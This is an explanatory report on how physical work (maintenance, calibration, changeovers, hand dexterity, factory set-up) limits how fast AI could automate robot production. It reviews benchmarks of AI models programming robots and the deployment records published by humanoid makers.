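# Physical constraints on how fast AI can automate robot maintenance and hardware production

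## What robots need from people, and what it takes to make more of them

A robot is a machine that moves itself or other objects under the control of a program, with some independence from a human operator. The international standards body ISO (2021) defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable manipulator (in practice, usually a mechanical arm) that can move along three or more axes.

Robots replace some human work, but people still have to design them, build them, teach them tasks and repair them. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA (1987), noted that early robot factories had produced a new type of employee, the "corrective maintenance worker", who was normally present while the robots ran. AI systems might take over much of this surrounding work. How much they take over, and how fast the number of robots could then grow, depends on which parts of the work are informational and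 which are physical. Once software can do an informational task, a million copies can do it at little extra cost, whereas a physical task needs a person or machine in the right place each time it is done.

### The life of one factory robot

Designing a robot arm that loads metal parts into a machine tool is mostly information work, such as drawings, strength calculations, simulations and control software. But engineers also build prototypes and run them until parts wear, which takes machine time however fast AI does the information work.

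Making robots is almost entirely physical work. Workers and machines cut metal, wind motors and assemble joints. A typical joint contains a reducer, a precision gearbox that turns the motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, report that the tolerances of these gearboxes are measured in micrometres. They also note that most of the effort in setting up a new factory goes into the production line rather than the building. People have to install and test precision equipment, work out the process and learn to operate it. Software could do the planning and some of the process design, but it could not physically install the equipment.

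The finished arm cannot do its job until an integrator, a firm that fits robots into particular plants, adds a gripper, sensors, safety barriers and conveyors. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for inspectors, describes the acceptance test, in which the integrator then checks the equipment against the site's utilities, machine interfaces and surroundings. The manual also cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many robot accidents happened outside normal operation, during installation, testing, programming and maintenance. These accidents indicate when people still enter the robot's workspace.

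Programming is the closest to pure information work. Usually, a trained worker uses a portable control device called a teach pendant to steer the arm to each position in the task at no more than 250 millimetres a second. The controller stores the positions and later replays them. Programmers can also work off-line, away from the robot. Manufacturers often use their own programming languages, and OSHA notes that workers may need special training in them. A language model might remove that obstacle, but a person or machine must still find out where the part actually sits, which may be two millimetres from its position in the drawing.

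Servicing robots involves both software tasks and physical work. *Robot Periodic Maintenance Specification* (2023), a service checklist for robot arms, includes reading the controller's error history and its forecast of when grease, belts and batteries will need renewal, which a program can do. It also has a technician check every joint for leaking grease and lubricate the joints that need it. Yaskawa, a Japanese robot maker, specifies a grease refill every 6,000 operating hours and new grease every 12,000 for its MH180 arm, and a new internal wiring harness at 24,000 hours for its MH24. An MH24 working a single shift of 2,000 hours a year would need the new harness after twelve years. If the arms ran around the clock, the MH24 would need it after 2.7 years, and the MH180 would need a grease refill every eight months. Most economic arguments for rapid robot growth assume machines that work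 day and night, so these shorter intervals would apply.

Some of the data inside a robot also depends on physical maintenance. DENSO Robotics' service schedule, *Interval and Purposes*, includes replacing the backup batteries every two years because they preserve the position data in the arm's joint sensors.

To repair a robot, a technician diagnoses the fault from error codes, sensor readings and perhaps the sound of a gearbox, then takes off the covers, fits the new part and recalibrates the joint. When the arm reaches the end of its life, workers unbolt it and install another. They can transfer the old program as a file, though it may need touching up. OSHA lists program touch-up among the jobs of maintenance workers, along with troubleshooting, tooling adjustment and recalibration, and says these tasks are so varied that it is difficult to write detailed rules for protecting the workers.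 The same variety makes the work hard to automate with a machine that repeats fixed motions.

### Preventive and corrective maintenance

Maintenance covers inspection, diagnosis, servicing, repair and the replacement of parts. The *Glossary* of Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering reference work, distinguishes preventive maintenance, which reduces the probability of a failure, from corrective maintenance, which follows a breakdown. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in *Research Suggests Significant Benefits to Investing in Advanced Machinery Maintenance* (2020), calls the corrective kind "reactive" and adds a third category, predictive maintenance, which is scheduled using data from the machine. For example, changing a car's oil every 3,000 miles is preventive, while changing it when the car's sensors indicate the need is predictive.

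In NIST's survey of American manufacturers, maintenance was on average 45.7% reactive, 31.8% preventive and 17.3% predictive. The plants that relied most on reactive maintenance had 3.3 times more downtime. These figures cover machinery in general, so they are only a rough guide to robots. Reactive maintenance also might not have caused the extra downtime, since a badly run plant might both plan less and have more downtime for other reasons.

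The most obvious way AI can help with robot maintenance is by predicting failures. *Data-based robot maintenance*, the robot maker ABB's account of its own service, describes finding the most heavily used robots in a customer's fleet and then examining those more closely for signs of overload. A good forecast lets the customer schedule a repair for a convenient time and may save some parts from early replacement, but a person still has to do the physical work, such as fitting a new gearbox.

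### Bodies and control

Robot arms mostly stay in one place while the work comes to them. Wheeled robots cross flat floors, and most of them are household vacuum cleaners. ISO calls an arm on a wheeled base a mobile manipulator. Quadrupeds walk on four legs and do inspection and security rounds. Humanoids have two legs, two arms and some kind of hands, and their appeal is that workplaces already fit the human body. Denain and Rivière judge that most humanoids now sell for research or marketing because they cannot yet do much useful work. The two estimate 2025 output at about 16,000 humanoids, compared with 570,000 arms.

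A robot's body affects how much human help it still needs. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, debates this with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics. Lee argues that for most tasks a simpler robot can do 90% of the job more cheaply than a humanoid and is easier to repair, as long as a person sets the box of parts beside it. Businesses that follow this logic will buy many robots but still employ people to do the rest.

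There are two broad ways to control a robot arm. A hand-written program moves the arm through motions that a person specified in advance, which works as long as every part arrives in the same place and orientation. Learned control instead uses a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples. To create the examples, people operate the robot remotely while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Training then adjusts the network until it produces similar movements from similar images. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that robots with learned control can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

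Reprogramming means any change to what a robot does. It may involve writing new code, retraining on newly recorded demonstrations, or changing the physical set-up with a different gripper and fixture. A trained network can run on every robot with the same body, but recording the demonstrations occupies people and machines for as long as the demonstrations last.

Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, thinks control has always been the main obstacle. Remote manipulators have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, so machines under competent control could do skilled work long before AI. Cotra leans towards the same view. Lee doubts that robot bodies are ready. A human hand has dense touch sensing and applies just enough force to lift an object without crushing it, and he thinks today's humanoids are far less durable than the human body. Binder's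 example is good evidence that crude hands can do skilled work, but it doesn't show how long a cheap hand would last in a factory, which is the part of Lee's objection that matters most for maintenance.

### Payback time and doubling time

Capital goods, such as machine tools, factories, power plants and robots, are goods that people use to make other goods. Factories can produce capital goods but not workers, and much of the argument about rapid growth starts from that difference.

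Payback time is how long a machine takes to produce value equal to its cost. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour. The robot pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous running. If it worked only 40 hours a week, payback would take 25 weeks. The example assumes a robot as capable as the worker, which nobody sells yet, and it leaves out repairs.

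Doubling time is the time in which a quantity doubles. If a stock grows at a constant continuous rate $g$, it doubles after a time $T$ such that $e^{gT} = 2$, which gives

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{g} \approx \frac{0.693}{g}.$$

A stock growing at 0.5 a year therefore doubles in 0.693 / 0.5, or about 1.4 years. The rate is continuous, meaning new machines start adding to growth at once, so the stock gains 65% over a full year. If the stock instead grew by 50% once at the end of each year, it would double in about 1.7 years.

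Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its publisher labels as rough, explains why robots would take longer to double in number than to earn back their price. In its example, a $100,000 humanoid does $240,000 of work a year, which gives a payback time of five months. But that price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made the robot, because the owner spreads the cost over perhaps ten years of output. To double the number of robots within a year, builders would have to pay for new factories within that year, and the factory cost per robot would rise about tenfold. Building quickly would add further costs. Forethought and Binder both estimate that the whole set of machines would take very roughly a year to double under full automation.

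Wear also limits the number of robots in use. Suppose factories make 100,000 robots a year and each lasts eight years. The number in use levels off at 800,000, after which all output replaces worn-out robots. If better maintenance extends their working life to twelve years, the same factories can support 1.2 million robots. Better maintenance can therefore partly substitute for more production, and AI that improved only repair would still increase the number of robots in use.

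### Two claims about AI and robots

Binder makes a strong version of the claim that AI removes the human limit on running and building robots. He argues that extra factories today would stand idle for lack of staff, because nobody can manufacture workers, however cheap machines become. An AI that could do every remote job could also control machinery, so factories could then produce labour too. Robots could repair robots, build factories and staff them, and the economy could reinvest its output in more capacity. Altman, who heads OpenAI, describes a similar sequence in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), in which people make the first million humanoids in the old way and those robots then run the supply chain, from mines to factories, that makes more. Forethought expects many kinds of machine, spread over many factories, to reproduce the whole collection together, so no single robot would have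 to copy itself.

This claim could still hold if robots broke down often. If each hour of robot work causes 0.2 hours of repair work, and robots do the repairs, a fifth of the fleet's hours go to upkeep and the rest remain for production. This fails only if each hour of work causes close to an hour of repairs, or if spare parts run short. Lee himself grants that an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could get by with humanoids that broke down every week.

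The other claim is that hardware grows only as fast as factories, parts, energy and materials allow. As Denain and Rivière put it, software spreads almost instantly, while each robot needs real components and a real factory. Even if a perfect robot brain were released tomorrow, there would be few robots for it to control. Building more robots requires more reducers, which require more grinding machines, and all of these require steel, electricity and buildings that take months or years to finish. Money can shorten some of these waits, but extra motors don't make up for missing reducers. Forethought, which expects very fast growth eventually, agrees that developers can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as they have trained it, but would need years to produce millions of humanoids.

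The economist Charles Jones extends the argument from parts to tasks in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Jones compares production to a chain and argues that growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of the weak links. Binder's answer is that if people must still handle one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen can move to it, and production can grow twentyfold before labour runs short again. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining task and can get to it. In a debate with Cotra, Lee gives two reasons to doubt this. The leftover jobs are scattered around the world, so a particular mine in Chile needs a person at that mine. Some jobs also depend on unwritten knowledge, such as the settings that keep one machine in a Taiwanese chip plant working. Cotra replies that developers would train AI on exactly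 those valuable skills, or that a capable enough system would work them out by trial and error. Binder's answer addresses a general shortage of labour better than a shortage of particular people in particular places.

The claims are partly compatible. Binder expects an economy with human-level AI to take several years to double its overall production, because few robots exist today and the machine tools for making more are scarce.

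### Human-run factories and fully automated industry

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Denain and Rivière, for example, ask how fast robot production can rise while people still run the factories. They assume ordinary engineers, managers and workers throughout, and mostly set aside robots helping to build robots. Their evidence is factory construction times, the current supply of parts and past surges in production.

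The other question is how fast an industry could grow if machines did all the physical and mental work of production. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) calculates a maximum growth rate for a fully automated economy from official records of what every American industry buys from every other, holding technology otherwise fixed. A one-year doubling time from this calculation is not a forecast of robot sales in 2028. The time a human crew takes to build a factory today is not a firm limit on robot crews either, since they could work through the night. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, complained that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

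In a middle case, AI has taken over the information work and people still do the physical work. Forethought imagines workers with cameras and microphones who receive instructions from an AI in real time. It estimates that better individual work would double physical output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double it again, for a total of about ten times today's level. All three figures are loose guesses. Even if they are right, the gain is a one-time increase that ends once people work about as well as they can, whereas a stock of self-reproducing machines keeps doubling.

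Full automation has an early phase, which starts from today's stock of equipment, and a later phase, when the economy has been rearranged for growth. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* objected that output of the most advanced chips would be hard to double every year. Binder replied that his figure describes the later phase, in which chips make up a small share of the capital, and that growth in the early phase is a separate problem. He takes up that problem in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, where the existing economy supplies the first equipment to a sector of robot-staffed factories and that sector reinvests everything it makes. The commenter still doubted that extra spending could make up for the long lead times of such a complex industry.

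## Controlled tests of AI programming robots

Reprogramming is the closest to pure information work of all the work people do for robots, so AI should be able to take it over early. Several research groups have tested this by letting an AI model program a robot or by training a robot on a new task. Even for strong models, success rates range from under 10% to nearly 100%. Much of this variation comes from how much people prepared beforehand and whether the AI could retry after a mistake.

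### Project Fetch

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a one-day experiment in August 2025. The AI company randomly split eight of its researchers and engineers into two teams and gave each team a four-legged robot. None of the eight had much experience with robots. One team could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, while the other had only the internet. The teams first used the manufacturer's handheld controller to make the robot bring back a beach ball. They then had to connect their own computers to the robot, read its camera and its lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances), and write a program to steer it. Finally, they had to write software for the robot to find and fetch the ball on its own.

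The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks and the other team finished six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was connecting to the hardware. There are several ways to connect to this robot, and some of the advice online is wrong. The team without Claude believed some of it, gave up on the easiest method and still had no connection at lunch. The organisers eventually gave it a hint. After that it wrote its steering program faster than the team with Claude, although the program showed only occasional still images while the other team's streamed video.

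Before the experiment, Anthropic checked whether its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, could do the tasks alone, but it got stuck connecting to the robot. A follow-up the next June, *Project Fetch: Phase two* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, on the programming tasks in three trials. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the initial prompt, and approved commands and each move to the next task. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the model took 9 minutes 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it.

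The model also wrote 1,045 lines of code, compared with 1,136 from the team without Claude and 10,309 from the team with Claude. The tenfold difference is probably not because the model wrote more economically, but because people with an AI assistant tried many approaches in parallel and kept a lot of code they didn't need.

Neither human team got the robot to fetch the ball on its own, and Opus 4.7 also failed. The model's program could find the ball, walk the robot behind it and knock it towards the start, but the pushes were poorly controlled. A beach ball rarely rolls exactly where the robot pushes it, so the program has to detect that the ball has gone off course, work out how the error relates to the last push, and adjust the next one. People did this fairly easily with the handheld controller after some practice. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that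 fetched the ball, so the robot was capable of the task. Ilie and colleagues think current models could also do it with more time and supporting software, but have not shown this.

The gap between 181 minutes and less than ten is too large to explain by there being only two teams, so it is good evidence that a model can now connect to one unfamiliar robot and write simple software for it very quickly. It doesn't show how often this would work on other robots. The human teams were also beginners, whereas a factory would hire a programmer who already knew the machine. Anthropic chose the tasks and timed its own product. The model used the robot's existing walking ability, so the test left out the low-level control of legs and joints.

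### Harder tasks and second attempts

*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 1,156 simulated tasks on 47 kinds of robot. It tested eight AI coding agents (models that write and run programs on their own) on a core set of 456 hard tasks. The agents could control the robot step by step, write a program for it or train a neural network. In the standard version, they received only the robot's sensor readings and usually could not restart the task. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 33.6%.

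The researchers removed tasks they judged easy or a weaker model had solved, so these success rates are not typical of robot work. Comparing versions of the same task is more informative. GPT-6 Astra solved 77% of 391 tasks when it could read the simulator's exact state and restart without limit, but only 30% under the standard conditions.

Wang and colleagues then added the missing advantages separately and together. The model solved 28% of the tasks without them, 45% when it knew the exact position of every object, 53% when it could restart, and 68% with both. The standard conditions raised failure rates most on steps that needed precision. Across the eight agents, assembly steps failed 34% of the time with full access and 80% without it. In one attempt to fit the front guard on a fan, Claude Opus 5.5 held the guard more than 36 degrees off the axis, although the fit allowed only five.

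Restarting a task in a simulator takes no effort, but on a factory floor a person or machine has to put the part back, and a dropped part may be broken. An AI that needs many attempts will therefore use up robot time and materials, even if running the AI costs almost nothing.

The models also solved fewer tasks when they had to reason in real time. On 54 tasks with moving objects or opponents, GPT-6 Astra solved 23 when the simulation paused while it reasoned and 17 when the simulation kept running. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 10 to 4. This resembles the beach-ball problem, in which a reasonable plan fails because the corrections come too late or are too crude. The software around the model also affects its score. GPT-6 Astra dropped from 34% to 22% on the 456 tasks when it ran in Anthropic's coding tool instead of OpenAI's.

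### Planning for several arms and writing controller code

Factories often put several robot arms in one cell, where they can share work but may collide. Planners must decide which arm does which job, in what order and along what path. They mostly do this by hand, which can take hundreds or thousands of hours for a single cell. In *RoboBallet*, Lai, Go and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to make these decisions together. The network trained for several days in randomly generated simulated cells, without human demonstrations. It could then plan for eight arms and 40 target positions in a new layout within seconds. The researchers also ran its plans on four real arms.

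Because the program plans quickly, the researchers could try many layouts, and they found arm positions that cut the time to complete a set of tasks by up to a third. The program could also plan around a broken arm almost at once, whereas engineers currently have to prepare a fallback plan for each arm in advance.

But the system only moves arms to targets. It counts a target as reached when the arm comes within 2.5 centimetres and 15 degrees, so another controller has to do the final approach. In the tests, any arm could do any task in any order, while real assembly usually has a fixed sequence. People still had to supply the geometry of the cell and the list of targets.

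Language models can write robot programs, but they rely on building blocks that people have made, such as a command to find and grasp an object. *CaP-X* (2026) tested 12 models on manipulation tasks and found that the models succeeded less often when they had fewer of these building blocks.

A cell also needs code that coordinates the arm with the machines around it. This code usually runs on a programmable logic controller, an industrial computer that reads sensors and switches motors, conveyors and grippers. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had six AI models write such code for 100 tasks and ran it in a simulated plant. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 84% of the easy cases, which involve a single basic function, and the same share of the medium cases, which combine several functions within one job. When independent jobs had to share equipment, its success rate fell to 24.5%. The researchers'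 reference programs completed every case without breaking a safety rule, which shows that all the tasks were solvable.

GPT-5.5's programs broke a safety rule in 65% of the hard motion-control runs and 32% of the hard parts-handling runs. Violations included making a forbidden movement and running a machine without its interlock, the condition that must hold before the machine may start. A basic check of the code's format and connections missed most of these violations. Of the GPT-5.5 cases that passed the check, 37% still failed or broke a safety rule in the plant.

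Each model wrote three separate programs for every task but could not run or revise any of them before the test. An agent that could watch the simulated plant and revise its program might do much better, given how much restarts helped in *Embodied First Exam*. However, Kim and colleagues also tried four methods of checking the code before submission, and these brought no consistent improvement. In one case, the AI wrote both the program and the rules for checking it, with the same misunderstanding in both. The code passed its checks, but the part never moved because the program would release it only after the receiving device confirmed that it had the part, which the device could not do until the release.

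Published pass rates for controller code can also overstate how many programs meet all their requirements. *SemaPLC* (2026) counts a program as verified if it satisfies at least 80% of the properties tested. A program could therefore pass while violating two of ten properties, even if one of the two required the robot arm to stop when someone opens the safety gate.

### Learning from demonstrations and practice

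Recent tests of learned control mostly start from a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers train the model on many tasks, and users then fine-tune it by training it further on their own demonstrations.

Chand and Villa Floran (2026), in *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, fine-tuned six of these models in simulation. On ten short tasks, five of the six models succeeded 97–99% of the time after 432 demonstrations. With 50 demonstrations, or about five per task, their success rates ranged from 31% to 94%. The model π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, was the most efficient at every number of demonstrations tested.

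The same model needed far more data in a real factory and still did worse. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt et al., 2026) describes using π0.5 at a Siemens plant in Erlangen, Germany. Two arms had to take a transparent bag of accessories from a pile and tuck it into a cardboard box so that the lid would close. People recorded roughly 900 demonstrations of this one task in a laboratory, then another 2,535 in the factory, which amounted to about ten hours. They also built fixtures to hold the box and bin in place, added lights, made special fingertips for the grippers and reviewed every recording by hand.

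After about two weeks on site, the success rate was still lower than the team expected. In 65% of the failed attempts, some of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product. In 23%, the robot picked up more than one bag because it could not detect where one transparent bag ended and the next began. The team thought better camera views would have prevented many of the failures, so the set-up was partly at fault, not only the learned control.

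*Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (2026) reports better results from a model trained on industrial tasks. The model assembled a control unit in 85% of attempts, sorted soft parts into kits every time and routed a bundle of wires in 61%. Its average over four tasks was 83%, compared with 28% for a fine-tuned π0.5, whose earlier training had not included industrial data. On a second type of robot it averaged only 60%, level with a competing method. Even at an 85% success rate, a robot on a production line that attempted one unit a minute would leave someone to deal with nine failures an hour.

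Practice can raise the success rate further. *HiL-ResRL* (Liu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate above 95% after an hour and a half of training on real robots with a person involved. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a training process that runs mostly without a person. Coding agents ran experiments on real two-armed robots, studied the recordings and rewrote the training code. The robots reached 99% success on tasks that included putting pins into 4-millimetre holes and cutting a zip tie.

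That 99% allows for eight retries. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success $p$, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^8,$$

which reaches 99% when $p$ is only about 0.44. A robot that failed more than half of its individual attempts could therefore get the same score. Real attempts are not independent, since the controller can react to what went wrong, and Xiao and colleagues reasonably point out that recovery is useful in itself. But in a factory each retry takes time and may damage the part.

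People also had to help before the agents could work alone. With human feedback and a few minutes of examples, the agents built three things for each task: safety limits on the robot's movement, a routine that put the objects back, and a program that used camera images and other readings to judge success. This setup was needed only once per task, and every robot in the group could use the results. Using eight robots instead of one cut the time to learn a block-pushing task from about five hours to two. The speedup was only about two and a half times, partly because the agents spent more time reading each other's results while the robots stood idle.

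*ENPIRE* also gives a reason to be careful with results from simulation. Three coding agents solved the block-pushing task in a simulator by writing and adjusting rules, but two of them failed on the real robot.

### A changeover step by step

A changeover is the switch of a production line from one product to another. For example, before an arm that loads short brackets into a drilling machine can start loading long ones, someone swaps the gripper fingers and the fixture that holds the bracket. In all of these tests, people did this kind of physical preparation or the simulator made it unnecessary.

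The next step is calibration, which means finding exactly where the camera, the new fixture and the gripper tip are relative to the arm. A two-millimetre error could jam the bracket. The tests largely skip this step. *Embodied First Exam* gives its agents images from calibrated cameras, and RoboBallet receives the position of every target and obstacle. Project Fetch comes closest to testing calibration, because the model had to read unfamiliar sensors and track the robot's position, but walking up to a beach ball requires far less accuracy.

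The tests cover motion best. RoboBallet can plan a collision-free path for the arm between the rack and the drilling machine, and a learned controller might handle the last few centimetres. None of these studies combined the two on a working line, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well the whole sequence would work.

Before the arm runs at full speed, an engineer has to check that the interlocks stop it if the drill is still turning or someone opens the gate. *PLCWorld* tests code for this kind of coordination, but it supplies the safety rules and a simulator that detects violations. In a factory, the engineer has to decide which rules apply and then test them on the real equipment. Project Fetch included a small example of what can go wrong. The team with Claude told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five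 metres away. An organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off.

Finally, workers make trial parts and correct whatever goes wrong. *ENPIRE* shows that AI can run this loop itself once it has a way to reset the scene and judge the result. At Erlangen, people did much of the work, describing the errors in each failed attempt to sort them into types. The brackets would be harder to reset than most laboratory tasks because a badly drilled bracket cannot be restored, so every failed trial would use up a new one.

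Even if AI made programming almost instant, other changeover tasks could therefore still delay a production line. If programming took four hours of an eight-hour changeover, removing it would only halve the changeover time. Measuring programming's actual share requires set-up times from real production lines.

### The dispute over hands and touch

Many of the failures happened when the robot had to handle something delicate or fit parts together. Better software might prevent these failures, or robots might need better hands and a sense of touch. Which of these is needed matters for maintenance too, since repair involves connectors, cables and screws in awkward places.

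Binder thinks competent control would be enough. Besides remote handling of radioactive material, his examples include remote surgery and underwater construction with remote-controlled submersibles. He also points to the split-hook prosthesis, which has two rigid fingers on a cable and no sense of touch. Amputees farm and weld with these hooks, and current robot hands are better. He adds that factory work requires so much dexterity because people designed factories around human workers. A robot doesn't need to grip a screwdriver if engineers can mount one on its arm.

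Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies have built vacuum cleaners and factory robots, writes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that several humanoid companies hope to teach their robots this control mainly from video of people using their hands. He argues that video leaves out most of the information. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 in each fingertip, and muscles and tendons also sense force.

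One of his examples is an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

Brooks also answers the argument that machine learning has overcome similar doubts before. Networks that recognise speech or images rely on methods that engineers had already developed for recording and transmitting sound and pictures so that people could understand them later, rather than learning from completely raw signals. There is no comparable tradition of recording, storing and playing back touch. He mentions one promising attempt, in which a person wears a glove attached to a robot hand with touch sensors, but considers it only a small step.

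These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Binder asks what existing hands could do with a good enough controller, while Brooks asks whether current training methods can produce one. Binder's examples also involve people who spent their whole lives learning how objects feel. Someone using a cable-operated hook can still feel the pull of the cable and the weight on the arm. So the hook is good evidence that simple fingers can do useful work, but weaker evidence that an AI could learn the work without any touch data.

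The match experiment shows that losing fingertip touch makes a delicate task much slower, but it doesn't settle the question either, because the woman did light the match and could still feel with the rest of her hand. The slowness might be acceptable for a cheap machine that works all night. But if robots did such tasks at a quarter of the speed, factories would need four times as many robots for the same output.

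The Erlangen trial offers some evidence for each side. People controlling the arms remotely could not reliably shake a bag to settle its contents or curl it to fit the box, although workers do both by hand. This counts against the idea that current hardware lacks only a competent operator, though the remote-control system and the awkward position of the arms may have been part of the problem. The team then found an easier method of the kind Binder has in mind, redesigning the task so that the arm lifted the bag and let gravity settle the contents.

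In *Embodied First Exam*, giving GPT-6 Astra the exact position of every object hardly helped it with precise steps. With this information, it solved 21% of the precise steps it had failed earlier, compared with 19% in a repeat run without it and 36% when it could restart. Perfect vision would probably not have been enough, which fits Brooks's argument, but practice partly made up for what was missing. The pin-insertion robots in *ENPIRE* also used force estimates to judge whether they had succeeded, so some crude touch information is already available.

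Brooks also says that nobody has made jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use, a problem that better training would not solve. He says most robots still use two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s. A more direct test would be to have skilled operators attempt a list of ordinary factory and repair jobs by controlling today's robot hands, for long enough to see how often the hands break. If the operators worked at a useful speed and the hands lasted, control would be the main remaining problem.

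## Records from working robots: set-up, breakdowns and human help

Records from robots working in factories and warehouses provide some evidence of how long robot hands and joints last, although under less controlled conditions than in a laboratory. They also cover the physical work of setting up a robot, which the programming tests mostly left out. Robot makers publish most of these figures themselves and disclose far more about hours worked and parts moved than about breakdowns.

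### Setting up on a working line

AGIBOT, a Shanghai company that makes humanoids, has put its G2 robots to work at Longcheer Technology's tablet factory in Nanchang, China. The robots take tablets off a conveyor, place them in testing equipment and sort the good ones from the defective ones. Li Long, who runs Longcheer's robotics division, says in an April press release from AGIBOT (2026) that the project took four months. AGIBOT claims in the same release that it integrated the robots into the production line within 36 hours, but this probably covers only the last step, when the robots moved onto the line.

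*China's AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the robots started on a secondary line in December and joined the main line in March. Engineers spent some of the time between the first deployment and late June finding and fixing about 60 problems. Sometimes a sensor misread its surroundings and the robot hit something. Other times, commands got lost because the robot and another machine used mismatched communication protocols.

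The American company Figure needed about as long at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the company delivered its Figure 02 humanoids within six months of first getting the model running and began full deployment within ten. That suggests roughly four months of on-site testing for one task, loading sheet metal.

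Later changes may go faster. CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) reports AGIBOT's claim that retraining for a changeover takes at most four hours and that the G2 can handle several product models without custom tooling. Li told Zhang that engineers still have to train the robots for every new application. Both can be true if a changeover means a new tablet model and an application means a new kind of job.

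Many of the 60 problems at Longcheer were software problems, but engineers could find them only by running the robots beside the other machines until something went wrong. But a corrected protocol can be copied to every robot on a similar line, so the hundredth robot should need much less work than the first. Agility Robotics, an American humanoid maker, plans on that basis. *Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026), an investor's reading of the company's filing with the US securities regulator, reports that the company expects to spend about $15,000 to deliver and install each robot, a tenth of the cost of building one.

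### What humanoid makers have disclosed

Figure's robots worked ten-hour shifts on weekdays. They ran for more than 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that the pilot used two robots. All of the performance data come from Figure. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) points out that BMW has not disputed them, but this is weaker evidence than measurements by BMW would be.

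The robots had to load three parts in each cycle of at most 84 seconds. At that pace, 90,000 parts would take about 700 hours, a little over half of the recorded running time. The rest might have been testing, waiting for the line or slower work, but Figure does not give a breakdown. Figure also set targets of more than 99% correct placement per shift and no human interventions, but did not publish results for either. A robot that only just met the placement target would have about four faulty cycles in a ten-hour shift.

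Agility's humanoid, Digit, mostly moves totes, the plastic boxes that warehouses use to store goods. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, gives the company's total as more than 65,000 operating hours at nine customer sites, the most of these three makers. Interesting Engineering puts the number of Digits in service at 40 to 150, which would mean an average of roughly 430 to 1,600 hours per robot. Even the higher average is less than one year of single shifts. Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025) reports the number of totes moved at one warehouse in Georgia, but not how many times the robots failed or needed human help.

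AGIBOT's press release gives a success rate of "over 99%" on the company's website but "over 99.9%" in the version distributed by the newswire AAP. At AGIBOT's stated output of about 3,000 tablets a shift, the first rate would allow up to 30 failures per shift and the second up to three.

In June, AGIBOT livestreamed six days of work at Longcheer. The reported success rate was 99.99% over more than 17,000 tablets. That implies about two failures, which matches the one incident Zhang describes. A robot lost communication with the test equipment, two tablets ended up stacked together, and a person had to step in. The robot reported the fault, moved to another station and resumed work about two minutes later.

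Accounts differ on how many hours the robots worked. Zhang reports that they worked from 8 a.m. to 7 p.m., or 66 hours over the six days. Robotics 24/7's *AGIBOT rolls off 15,000th robot from production line* gives AGIBOT's figure of about 100 cumulative hours, and the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) describes continuous operation day and night, which would be about 144 hours. Zhang's account is the most believable, since it follows the factory's schedule and includes the failure. The trial is still unusually good evidence for this industry, because outsiders could watch it and the line belonged to a customer.

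### A success rate is not availability

Availability is the share of scheduled time in which a machine can work. If a factory schedules a robot for 500 hours a month and the robot has 99% availability, it cannot work for five of those hours.

The downtime at a 99% success rate per task depends on how long each failure stops the robot. Suppose a robot does one task every 20 seconds, so it fails 1.8 times per hour of running. If it can put each failed part in a reject bin and carry on, it loses no working time. If every failure stops it for two minutes until someone clears the fault, it loses 3.6 minutes per hour of running, which lowers its availability to about 94%. Someone would also have to help it 900 times in 500 hours of running.

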